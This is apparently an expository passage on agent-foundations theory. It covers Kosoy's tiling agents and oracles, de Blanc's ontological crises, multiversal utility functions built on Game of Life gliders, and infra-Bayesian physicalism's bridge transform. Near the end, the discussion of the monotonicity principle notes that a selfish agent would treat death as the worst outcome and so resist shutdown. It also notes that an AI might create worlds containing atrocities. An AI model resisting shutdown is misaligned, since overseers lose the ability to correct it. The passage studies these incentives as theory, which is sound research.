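The box means "$T_\kappa$ proves", and the square brackets mean that $\kappa - 1$ replaces $\kappa$ throughout. So if $\kappa$ is positive, anything that $T_\kappa$ proves is true when $\kappa$ is lowered by one. Limiting the claim to this lower value is enough to avoid the contradiction.

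Kosoy adapted the idea to her metric by giving the agent an oracle, which is a black box. The agent can name any number, and the oracle answers whether $\kappa$ is greater. The agent believes that $\kappa$ is finite, so it expects the answer to be no for large enough numbers, but the oracle always answers yes. The agent may take an action if it has a proof that the action achieves its goal whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $n$, for some $n$ that the oracle has confirmed. Kosoy proved that, under certain conditions, such an agent may create a successor that follows the same rule, and that this can continue indefinitely. She also wrote that combining the rule with the metric raised questions she did not fully understand.

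One limitation is that the agent wrongly expects its chain of successors to end. It thinks $\kappa$ is finite, so it expects that the oracle will eventually answer no to some successor, which will then be unable to build another agent like itself. In *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Kosoy tried to correct this by letting $\kappa$ stand for *ordinals*, which extend the natural numbers past infinity. The agent could then have proved that the chain would go on for ever. But the proof needs to lower $\kappa$ by one, and some ordinals, such as the first infinite one, have no immediate predecessor. Kosoy added a note that the formalism was wrong and left the post up for the discussion.

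The finite version survived, but a commenter called So8res suspected that it was vulnerable to the *procrastination paradox*, and Kosoy agreed. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent can leave the button to its successor, because it trusts the successor to make sure it gets pressed. If every agent reasons this way, nobody presses the button.

Kosoy's answer was to restrict the goals to those where, if a sequence of actions fails to achieve the goal, the failure is already certain after some finite number of steps. "The air never falls below 10 °C" is a suitable goal because any failure happens at a definite minute, whereas "Somebody cleans the vents eventually" is not, because somebody could always still clean them later. The corresponding requirement for utility functions is semicontinuity, which here means that if a history falls short of some level of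 utility, some finite opening part of it must already guarantee the shortfall. This is weaker than the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require, but it still excludes the first version of Mennen's waiting game. Kosoy did not consider the restriction severe.

The oracle in any real agent is a piece of hardware, and the proof assumes that each successor has one that answers correctly. Kosoy saw no difficulty as long as self-modification means reprogramming the same machine with the same oracle attached. She thought an agent could check a new oracle to at least some finite level of confidence, but she did not claim to have solved that problem satisfactorily.

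## Valuing worlds that break the assumed laws

Kosoy's two-world metric computes utility on the physical history $Y$, which can be any sequence of numbers. Its average therefore requires a utility for every possible world, including worlds that contain nothing the designer had in mind. The engineer can say what a winter at 20 °C is worth, but she must also assign a utility to a universe of quantum fields with no obvious "temperature of the greenhouse" in it, and to a universe where heat flows from cold to hot. Omitting such worlds from the sum has the same effect as giving them a utility of zero, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

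Hibbard's learned models raise a smaller version of this problem, since a designer's specification may match nothing in the model. When an agent replaces one model of the world with another, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, which resembles the greenhouse, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not mention them at all.

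### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc represents each ontology as a *finite state model* with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent sends the model a motor symbol. The model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the previous state, and then returns a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A transition matrix $T^x$ gives the transition probabilities for each motor symbol $x$, and an output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ must use the same symbols.

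The programmer has defined the utility function $U$ on the states of $O_0$. To carry it across, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over the old states $r$:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. If the models are the same apart from those names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, $\phi$ should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, one should be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into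 the old model, applying the old transition matrix and translating the result back. The search chooses both maps to minimise the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in both output terms, which makes the dimensions of the matrices incompatible. De Blanc's description in words gives the terms above.)

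He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which keeps making small changes that reduce the mismatch, from random starting points. The search found several local optima, and the best of 10 runs gave this map:

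| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility carried across |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should, but this goal is easy to translate because the agent can recognise the right end by sight. If the goal had been old cell 2, the same map would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. This may be a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the original goal implies it. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

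De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models, and the search is intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when a model is continuous. He also wonders whether a single model with utilities for only some states could replace the set of competing models. The agent would then have to extend the utility function to the remaining states.

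In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value can change when the two distributions are swapped. He gives no reason in the paper. His first requirement also limits the method. If two old states look the same and respond to every action in the same way, but the programmer values them differently, the structure of the models is not enough to determine which new state corresponds to which.

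### Gliders in any universe

De Blanc's method translates between two given models, but Kosoy needed a utility function that covered every computable universe. She outlined one in the post that introduced the two-world metric, using the example of an agent that cares about Conway's Game of Life.

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Kosoy's agent wants gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid, and gives less weight to later ones.

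To extend this goal to all universes, she first fixes a decoding that turns any sequence $Y$ into a history of a grid. The history need not follow the rules. She then separates the cells at each step into those whose state follows from the previous step by the rules and those whose state violates them. The original utility function values the obeying cells. It must make sense on a grid with holes in it, so Kosoy assumes that it is in some way local, as a count of gliders is. A separate rule values the violating cells, and the total utility is the sum of the two parts. She suggests three possible rules:

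- Violating cells have no utility.
- Each violating cell has a constant utility, discounted over time.
- Each unit of the boundary between obeying and violating cells has a constant utility, discounted over time.

Kosoy returned to the construction in 2015 in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. There she represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence $x$ of zeros and ones, and uses a version of the second rule with a negative constant:

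$$U^*(x) = \sum_t \beta^t\,\big(g_t - c\,v_t\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the number of gliders among the obeying cells at step $t$, $v_t$ is the number of violating cells, $\beta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a positive constant.

### A grid worked by hand

A small example shows how much depends on the rule for violating cells. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a computer runs the Game of Life, and the agent can overwrite the computer's memory between steps. The grid is empty at step 0 and would stay empty under the rules. The agent can leave it alone or switch on some cells at step 1, in a diamond or a slab:

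```
Diamond                  Slab
step 1     step 2        step 1     step 2
                         . . .      . # .
. # .      . # .         # # #      # . #
# . #      # . #         # # #      # . #
. # .      . # .         . . .      . # .
```

Each live cell in the diamond has two live neighbours, so the diamond survives unchanged. In the slab, the four corner cells have three live neighbours and survive, while the two middle cells have five and die. The cells directly above and below the middle of the slab have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. The resulting ring of six cells then stays unchanged.

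Suppose the original utility function gives 10 points for a stable pattern at step 2. (Gliders would need a larger grid.) Every live cell at step 1 violates the rules, because no cell can come alive on an empty grid. Every cell obeys the rules at step 2, so the diamond has 4 violating cells and the slab has 6.

For the boundary rule, picture each cell at each step as a cube. Four of its faces touch neighbouring cells, and the other two touch the same cell one step earlier and one step later. The diamond's four cubes share no faces, so its boundary has 24 faces. The slab's six cubes meet at seven places, each of which hides two faces, so its boundary has $36 - 14 = 22$ faces. All the violations happen at the same step, so the example leaves out the discount.

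| Rule for violating cells | Leave the grid empty | Diamond | Slab | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No utility | 0 | 10 | 10 | Diamond or slab |
| −1 per cell | 0 | 6 | 4 | Diamond |
| −0.25 per face | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | Slab |

Under the first rule, the agent will break the laws of Life whenever doing so produces something it values. Under the second, it uses as few violations as possible. Under the third, it keeps violations together, and large lawless regions are penalised relatively lightly. For example, a 10 by 10 block of cells that breaks the laws for ten steps contains 1,000 violating cells but has only 600 faces. With a penalty of 1 per face, the agent would leave the grid empty. With a positive constant for each violating cell, it would gain from lawlessness itself and might prefer random noise to gliders. The original function applies only to lawful grids, so it does not determine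 which rule is right, and the designer has to add a new preference.

### How much the decoding matters

Kosoy argued that the choice of decoding has only a weak effect. Suppose a program produces a universe where the Game of Life appears in some other simple encoding. Adding a $K$-bit transcoder gives a longer program whose output works with the chosen decoding. This program has $2^{-K}$ times the weight of the original, so changing the decoding changes the weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$.

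She gave the same argument when a commenter asked whether her function would recognise a Game of Life running on his computer. A program that describes the physical universe, followed by a short program that extracts the cells from the computer's memory, produces a sequence that the decoding can read.

The bound is correct but can be large. A 20-bit transcoder already allows a factor of about a million. Another commenter pointed out that such factors do limited harm in prediction, because they cause at most about $K$ errors before the evidence corrects them. No evidence corrects a utility function in this way. The commenter also argued that someone could make the agent respond to any observation with a silly action by choosing a decoding that gives more weight to histories where that action pays off. Kosoy accepted that the prior over histories depends on the decoding, but replied that this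 dependence was only as strong as the Solomonoff prior's dependence on its universal machine, and that such differences became negligible for agents with a lot of evidence.

But the choice of universal machine can matter a great deal to an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves this for AIXI with a "dogmatic" prior. For any computable policy $\pi$, this prior adds an environment that behaves like the usual mixture $\xi$ of all environments while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The added environment has weight $1/2$, and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/2$. AIXI then follows $\pi$ for as long as $\xi$ assigns $\pi$ an expected reward above $\varepsilon$. It never finds evidence against the added environment, which makes the same predictions as $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$. If $\varepsilon$ is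 0.001, the weights of the original environments shrink by a factor of only 2,000, equivalent to about 11 bits of extra program length.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding exploration can ease such problems for AIXI. Exploration would not help with a badly chosen decoding, because an agent that tries an action and sees the result still doesn't learn what that result is worth.

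In the greenhouse, a three-bit change in description length can reverse the ranking of two designs. Design A, which relies on the register, scores higher than design B if the register flips in less than about 5.3% of the weighted worlds. Suppose the share is 1%, and a new decoding shortens the descriptions of the worlds with a flip by three bits relative to the others. Their weight rises eightfold and their share rises to about 7.5%, so B now scores higher.

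Kosoy's argument works best when a change of decoding affects all the relevant worlds equally. In her three example encodings, the first uses 1 for live cells and 0 for dead ones, the second reverses this, and the third determines each cell from the parity of all the bits so far. An agent inside a Game of Life universe has much the same effect on the number of gliders under all three. If a new decoding multiplies the weight of every history that the agent can influence by the same factor, the agent's preferences between actions stay the same, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the factor is the same for every history.

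In the comments, Kosoy also considered the view that only the product of utility and prior weight is meaningful. On this view, changing the universal machine amounts to changing the utility function, so the designer's choice of decoding is partly a choice about what to value.

Her second follow-up, Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, deals with an agent that has discovered a physical theory. The agent would like to replace its average over all possible sequences with an average over the universes that the theory allows. This fails if the theory and the utility function describe the same universe in different encodings. Kosoy therefore adds up the results of many short re-encoding programs $r$, each with its usual weight. Written loosely, the approximation is

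$$E[U] \approx C + \sum_r 2^{-\ell(r)}\, E_{\text{theory}}\big[\,U(r(x))\,\big]$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the length of $r$ in bits. If the theory and the utility function both describe the Game of Life in different ways, the program that translates between them contributes most to the agent's choice. The programs must also run quickly, or an agent with limited computing power could not evaluate the translated sequences. The constant $C$ stands for all the universes where the theory is false, and the approximation ignores any influence that the agent has on them.

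### Adding and multiplying

An agent that assigns the same constant utility to every world in a set acts as if those worlds could never happen, provided that it cannot influence the set's probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents that can bet on a coin. The first is certain that the coin will land tails. The second is unsure, but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. Both are willing to bet on tails at any odds.

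This gives a way to test Kosoy's claim about addition. She wrote that because her construction adds the two parts, the agent does not behave as if it expects the universe to follow the rules of Life. Suppose a designer instead multiplies the utility of the obeying cells by 1 if the whole history is lawful and by 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the event that the history is lawful. The expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is then

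$$E[\,U \cdot 1_{\mathcal{L}} \mid \pi\,] = P(\mathcal{L} \mid \pi)\; E[\,U \mid \mathcal{L}, \pi\,]$$

If the agent cannot change the probability of $\mathcal{L}$, the first factor is the same for every policy. The agent therefore chooses as if the laws were certain to hold.

A milder version would multiply the utility by some $p$ below 1 for each violation. This affects expected utility in the same way as multiplying the history's prior weight by $p$ for each violation, which was Kosoy's first, "ad hoc" way of making an agent trust its hardware. The two-world metric removed that trust from the prior over physical worlds, and a multiplicative utility function would bring it back.

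With addition, a world with one violation keeps the value of all the parts that obey the laws, so the agent has a reason to prepare for that world. Suppose the assumed laws of the greenhouse rule out register flips, but the register actually flips in 10% of winters. If violations themselves have no utility, adding gives the same scores as before, 0.90 for design A and 0.945 for design B. If any flip multiplies the utility by zero, A still scores 0.90, but B scores only $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. Under multiplication, A scores higher than B at every fault rate below 100%.

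Kosoy's claim therefore holds for worlds with isolated violations, but it weakens as the violations spread. If no lawful region is large enough to hold a glider, the first part of the sum is zero whatever the agent does. Under the rule that gives violating cells no utility, the agent then acts as if such worlds could not exist. The other two rules give it a reason to act there only if it can change the number or arrangement of the violations.

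The test also assumed that the agent cannot influence whether the laws hold. A multiplicative agent that can influence this has a strong motive to protect the laws. An additive agent may have a similar motive if violations incur a penalty, and Kosoy accepted that her agent might strongly prefer a lawful universe.

### From gliders to human values

Kosoy expected utility functions that describe human preferences to have a similar form, with the Game of Life replaced by an "innate" model of people, their emotions and their interactions. The agent would then care about anything that a simple program can decode into this model, including biological humans and emulated brains. She noted a slight resemblance to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which even scattered events can make up a mind if there is some way to read them as one. In Kosoy's proposal, though, complicated readings count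 for very little. Some program could decode the molecules of a frozen greenhouse as healthy tomatoes, but if the program were 1,000 bits long, the result would have a weight of only $2^{-1000}$.

A commenter objected that gliders and similar high-level objects are hard to find in a description of physics, so defining the decoding might be most of the work. The commenter also worried about models that must be exactly right, without exceptions even for cosmic rays. Kosoy separates cells that obey the rules from cells that violate them, which handles isolated exceptions in the Game of Life, where exact rules determine whether each cell obeys. Nobody has comparable rules for a healthy tomato or a human friendship, so it is unclear how to divide a physical world into parts that follow the innate model and parts that violate it.

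Other objections concerned the distant future. With a discount factor of 1/2, the thousandth step has a weight of only about $2^{-1000}$. But another program can skip the first 1,000 steps and start its output there. If this takes 20 extra bits, the same events also get a weight of about one in a million. The effective discount is therefore much slower than the one the designer wrote down, and it favours moments that are easy to specify. Kosoy defended a penalty for remote places, arguing that Boltzmann brains would otherwise dominate the total. A commenter agreed that some penalty was necessary but saw no reason to care more about an easily specified moment than about others equally far away. The commenter suggested that the Solomonoff prior might only limit how much a finite being can care about different parts of the universe. Kosoy answered that each universe can be thought of as running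 in many simulations, with the parts that are easy to locate appearing in more of them.

She also requires utility to be bounded so that the averages converge. One commenter doubted that human preferences would be bounded in a universe where people could live forever. Kosoy replied that the expected value of a computable unbounded function would almost always diverge, because even short programs can produce enormous utilities, and as programs get longer, these utilities grow much faster than the programs' weights shrink. A bounded function can still reward endless life. Her example gives $1 - e^{-T/\tau}$ for a life of $T$ years, where $\tau$ is a constant, and 2 for an endless life.

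The Solomonoff prior also leaves out universes that no program can compute, and a commenter thought that they should have some weight. Kosoy replied by imagining an alien device that seems to solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this in general. She would always prefer a computable explanation, such as that the device searches for proofs in a powerful formal theory. The commenter thought that evidence could eventually rule out every simple theory of that kind, and wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built an AI that assumes the universe is computable and might be unable to revise that assumption.

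## Locating an agent by the computations the world runs

Kosoy's utility functions of 2014 and 2015 take a physical history as input, so they need a decoding that finds objects such as gliders or tomatoes in it. In 2021 she and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory in which value depends on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. In this theory, an agent is located wherever the universe runs the agent's source code. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".

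Kosoy and Appel wanted to do without *bridge rules*, the part of a hypothesis that connects the laws of physics with one agent's observations and actions. Physics alone does not determine which lump of matter the agent is. AIXI has to learn this from data, and it initially treats being a robot as about as probable as being a clump of dust in outer space. It also gives too much weight to some strange hypotheses. If somebody throws a towel over its camera, every pixel turns black. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when that happens adds few extra bits. The same hypothesis would be very long if it had to describe a camera under a towel in terms of particles.

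A decoding for a utility function is also a bridge rule and has the same defect. Once a hypothesis includes a translation from physics into paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

AIXI's guarantees assume that its hypotheses include the true environment, but an embedded agent cannot rely on this assumption. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that she and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to analyse reinforcement learning without it.

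An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is a set of probability distributions. The agent treats each distribution as possible, without considering any more likely than the others, and chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. (A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so lower is better.) The idea extends the *credal sets* of imprecise probability theory, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* notes.

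Suppose the engineer knows only that the chance of a register flip over the winter is between 1% and 8%. Design A, which relies on the register, has an expected loss equal to that chance. Design B, which mostly follows a timetable, has an expected loss of 0.05 plus a twentieth of that chance. An engineer who treats all values in the range as equally likely uses the average, 4.5%, and prefers A, which has an expected loss of 0.045 compared with about 0.052 for B. An infra-Bayesian engineer uses the worst case, 8%, and prefers B, which has an expected loss of 0.054 compared with 0.08 for A.

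Formally, the sets contain *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that the numbers may add up to less than 1. A belief $\Theta$ is a closed, convex set of contributions that also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. The expected value of a loss $f$ is the highest that any member gives:

$$\Theta(f) := \max_{\theta\in\Theta} \sum_x \theta(x)\, f(x)$$

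### The bridge transform

A physicalist agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics, because it cannot run every program to see the output. Kosoy and Appel write $\Gamma$ for the set of all ways to assign an output to every program under consideration. One assignment, $y$, might give "yes" for a program that tests whether 13,872,901,381 is prime and "heater on" for the greenhouse program given a reading of 18 °C. Most assignments give at least one program the wrong output, but the agent may not know which assignments these are.

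$\Phi$ is the set of possible physical states. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one might describe molecules and another quantum fields. A hypothesis is a belief $\Theta$ about pairs $(y, x)$, with $y$ from $\Gamma$ and $x$ from $\Phi$. The belief covers pairs because physics and mathematics constrain each other. If a working calculator shows 63 after somebody enters 7 × 9, then $y$ must give 63 as the product.

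The *bridge transform* turns such a belief into a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. The new element, $\alpha$, is the set of assignments that the physical world does not rule out. The universe runs a program if every assignment in $\alpha$ gives the same output for it. If the outputs differ, nothing in the physical world depends on which one is right. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that for nothing to depend on the value of 7 × 9, nobody could ever have worked out the product or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

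The test for a triple is whether the mathematics could change while the physics stayed the same. A contribution $\theta$ on triples belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, the bridge transform of $\Theta$, if it satisfies two conditions:

- $\theta$ gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
- Take any rule $s$ that replaces each assignment $y$ with an assignment $s(y)$. Apply it to $\theta$, delete the triples in which $s(y)$ falls outside $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

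In a simple example, the universe consists of a lamp that is off or on, and the only program, $P$, outputs 0 or 1. The agent has no information about the output, so its belief allows any probability that $P$ outputs 1.

Suppose the belief is that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. Then $P$ runs when the output is 0 and the lamp is off. If $P$ did not run, the triple would be $(0, \{0,1\}, \text{off})$. This triple fails the test because a rule that changes the output to 1 turns it into the pair $(1, \text{off})$, which the belief excludes. The triple $(0, \{0\}, \text{off})$, in which $P$ runs, passes because changing the output to 1 takes it outside $\alpha$, and the definition deletes the changed triple.

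Now suppose the lamp is on or off with equal probability, whatever the output. Changing the output to 1 leaves a pair that the belief allows, so $P$ may not be running.

Kosoy and Appel prove a formula that covers these cases and everything in between. Let $\varphi(0)$ and $\varphi(1)$ be the probability distributions over physical states for the two outputs. The greatest probability that $P$ does not run is

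$$1 - d_{TV}\big(\varphi(0), \varphi(1)\big)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

| How the lamp behaves | $d_{TV}$ | Greatest probability that $P$ does not run |
|---|---|---|
| It shows the output | 1 | 0 |
| It shows the opposite of the output | 1 | 0 |
| It shows the output 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 |
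| It is on half the time, whatever the output | 0 | 1 |

The unreliable lamp behaves exactly like one that shows the output 80% of the time and follows a fair coin the other 20%. The coin matches the output half the time, so the lamp matches it 90% of the time overall.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because the bridge transform never rules out that a program runs. Kosoy and Appel consider this unavoidable if learning more about the world is to narrow the possibilities. A closer look at the lamp could always reveal a tiny detail that depends on $P$.

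The construction also needs beliefs that are sets. If the agent were certain from the start that $P$ outputs 0, no triple could have an $\alpha$ that contains 1, and $P$ would count as running in every universe. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program is always running.

### A loss function on programs

The loss function $L(y, \alpha)$ depends on what the programs output and which of them the universe runs. It does not take the physical state as input, so the same function applies to a universe of molecules and a universe of quantum fields. When the agent adopts a new physical hypothesis, it applies the bridge transform to that hypothesis and keeps the same loss function. This avoids de Blanc's ontological crisis because the ontology on which the loss function is defined never changes.

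To define a loss for gliders, the designer begins with an ordinary loss function for complete histories of the Game of Life. Kosoy and Appel then look for pieces of such histories that the universe computes. Each piece must contain all the earlier cells that affect its later ones, and every assignment in $\alpha$ must agree that the later states follow from the earlier ones under the rules. The physicalist loss is

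$$L_{\text{phys}}(\alpha) := \min_{(C,h)}\;\; \max_{g \text{ extends } h} L(g)$$

where $C$ is the set of cells in a piece, $h$ gives their states, and $g$ is a complete history. The formula takes the best piece that the universe computes and assumes the worst about the rest of its history.

Unlike Kosoy's earlier construction, this definition needs no separate rule for cells that break the laws of Life. If somebody overwrites a computer's memory with a stable diamond and the computer then works out the next steps, the universe computes a history that starts from the diamond, and that history counts with no penalty for the overwriting.

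For an agent that wants diamonds, the designer picks a physical theory in which "diamond" has a definition, and the relevant programs are simulations of that theory. Two theories might agree about diamonds in the actual universe but disagree about them in other possible universes. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They left open how to handle theories whose laws involve chance.

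They expect human preferences to work in much the same way, but the designer would still have to write a theory of people as a program. The designer would also need a similar theory for the grower's tomatoes, and the bridge transform does not provide one.

### Finding the agent through its source code

$G$ is the agent's source code, and $G(h)$ is the program that runs $G$ on a history $h$ of actions and observations. $\Gamma$ covers these programs, among others, so the bridge transform already determines which of the programs $G(h)$ the universe runs. The agent therefore needs no bridge rule to find itself. It can learn its own code by *quining*, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text.

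This allows for any number of copies, including none. A hypothesis under which the universe is likely to run $G$ influences the agent's choice more, because the choice makes little difference under the other hypotheses. The agent can therefore give more weight to a theory that explains its existence, as evolution explains human existence. AIXI cannot do this, because it takes its own existence for granted.

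To evaluate a policy $\pi$, one supposes that $G$ outputs what $\pi$ prescribes. The supposition applies wherever the universe runs $G$, including inside a predictor that simulates the agent, which makes the decision theory similar to UDT. UDT would apply it to every history. Kosoy and Appel object that the agent would then be responsible for copies that somebody had started with fake memories, and that an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its memory. They apply the supposition only to a history $h$ that meets two conditions:

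- At every earlier point in $h$, the universe ran $G$, and $G$ output the action that $h$ records.
- The observations in $h$ agree with $y$ about the results of any programs the agent ran on its computer.

The loss of the policy is then

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) := \max_{\theta} \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the contributions that the bridge transform allows after averaging over the agent's hypotheses and that give weight only to pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which $G$ follows $\pi$ on all such histories.

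Kosoy and Appel call this treatment of memory tentative. They do prove that the theory agrees with the Cartesian one, as it should, when a hypothesis describes an ordinary separation of agent and environment and the agent cannot simulate itself in situations that never arise. The physicalist loss of a selfish agent then equals the usual expected loss.

### A chip that runs a slightly different program

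A register flip turns the greenhouse program $G$, which targets 20 °C, into a program $G'$ that targets 4 °C. The bridge transform does not measure how close two programs are. Its result depends on whether the physical world reveals the outputs of $G$, and this sometimes has little to do with whether the chip works.

If a technician connects the heater the wrong way round, it is off whenever $G$ outputs "on" and on whenever $G$ outputs "off". The plants freeze, but the universe still runs $G$ on every reading, as with the lamp that shows the opposite. If the connection is random and no record of it remains, the heater's state gives no information about the output. But if the wiring remains and shows which way the heater was connected, the output can be worked out from the heater and the wiring together, so the universe does run $G$.

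The flipped register is more complicated. Both $G$ and $G'$ turn the heater on at 2 °C, but only $G$ does at 10 °C. If the hypothesis includes the fact that the two programs agree at 2 °C, a chip that runs $G'$ on that reading also counts as running $G$ on it. If the hypothesis treats the two programs' outputs as unrelated, the chip does not count as running $G$ at all. So whether a flawed machine realises its design can depend on the reading and on how much logic the hypothesis contains.

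The rule about memories makes this stricter. Suppose the chip leaves the heater off at 10 °C and records this. $G$ would have turned the heater on, so no later history with this record meets the first condition. The losses that follow still count, but the score no longer depends on what the design would do in that situation. A design that could notice its mistake and recover would score no better for it. Kosoy's first metric of 2014 had a similar weakness, since it counted only the first violation of the hardware's rules.

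Another difficulty arises with the engineer's original one-register and three-register programs, which give the same output for every series of readings. If every hypothesis in the prior is consistent with this fact, then so is each set $\alpha$, and the universe runs one program exactly when it runs the other. If the loss function also depends only on the plants, the two designs get the same score. The theory can represent an engineer who chooses between two chips, because her choice is an action with different physical effects. But the score it assigns to the program itself does not reflect the redundancy, and neither did the Legg–Hutter measure.

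The newer theory has one advantage over the two-world metric of 2014, which excluded the rival company's chips. It includes any chip that runs $G$, wherever the code came from.

Kosoy and Appel do not say how to score a design on a machine that runs a slightly different program. They listed uncertainty about the agent's source code as a direction for future work, and a later note on the post suggests that quining may make that work unnecessary. Quining does not solve the greenhouse problem, because a quining program carries a description of its own text, and a stray particle can change the part that runs without changing the description. The chip would then run $G'$ while reasoning about a universe that runs $G$. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that physicalist agents can easily reason about their own hardware, but that formal guarantees need assumptions such as an uncorrupted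 memory.

### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform never excludes the possibility that a program runs, which restricts what an agent can want. Suppose $P$ simulates a person in agony, and the designer sets the loss to 1 if $P$ runs and 0 otherwise. The agent judges each universe by its worst case, which always includes $P$ running. Every universe therefore has a loss of 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer one where the lamp is independent of $P$.

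Kosoy and Appel prove that the same thing happens in general. Replacing a loss function with its nearest *monotone* version never changes an expected loss, so a designer might as well use a monotone function from the start:

$$\alpha \subseteq \alpha' \;\Rightarrow\; L(y,\alpha) \le L(y,\alpha')$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means the physical world determines more facts about programs. Roughly, the more programs the universe runs, the better. Kosoy illustrates this in the comments with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer either room, but experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing only one, and experiencing neither must be the worst outcome.

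So for a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much suffering that world contains. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel also note that treating death as the worst outcome makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

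They offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and a separate theory might describe Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, since each death is its first. An agent that seems to prefer death to agony may simply expect something other than complete non-existence.
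- The principle may be correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also considered how much harm the principle would do if an AI acted on a monotone version of its user's loss function. They expected close to optimal results in all probable scenarios. The AI might wrongly choose a terrible future over the destruction of everything, but something would already have gone badly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for this with one user, but an AI serving several users might give each one a world, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob. They said the question needed more careful analysis.

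About a year later, Kosoy still thought monotonicity was the strongest objection to the theory. A commenter asked how the framework could model humans, who can imagine outcomes worse than death, and her short answer was "I don't know".

The 2025 post removes the principle by making the bridge transform *conservative*. The new transform keeps only those contributions allowed by the original that leave as much of the mathematics open as possible, then adds whatever else is necessary for a consistent belief. A program now runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. If the lamp is independent of $P$, then under the new transform $P$ does not run, and the agent can prefer that universe to one where $P$ does. A selfish agent also no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy alone.

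With the original transform, an agent that learns something can only narrow down its beliefs about which programs run. The conservative version lacks this property, as Kosoy and Appel had predicted when they mentioned a simple workaround of this kind. The 2025 post gives a counterexample in a universe with one physical state and one program, whose output is either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program does not run, but once it learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program does run.

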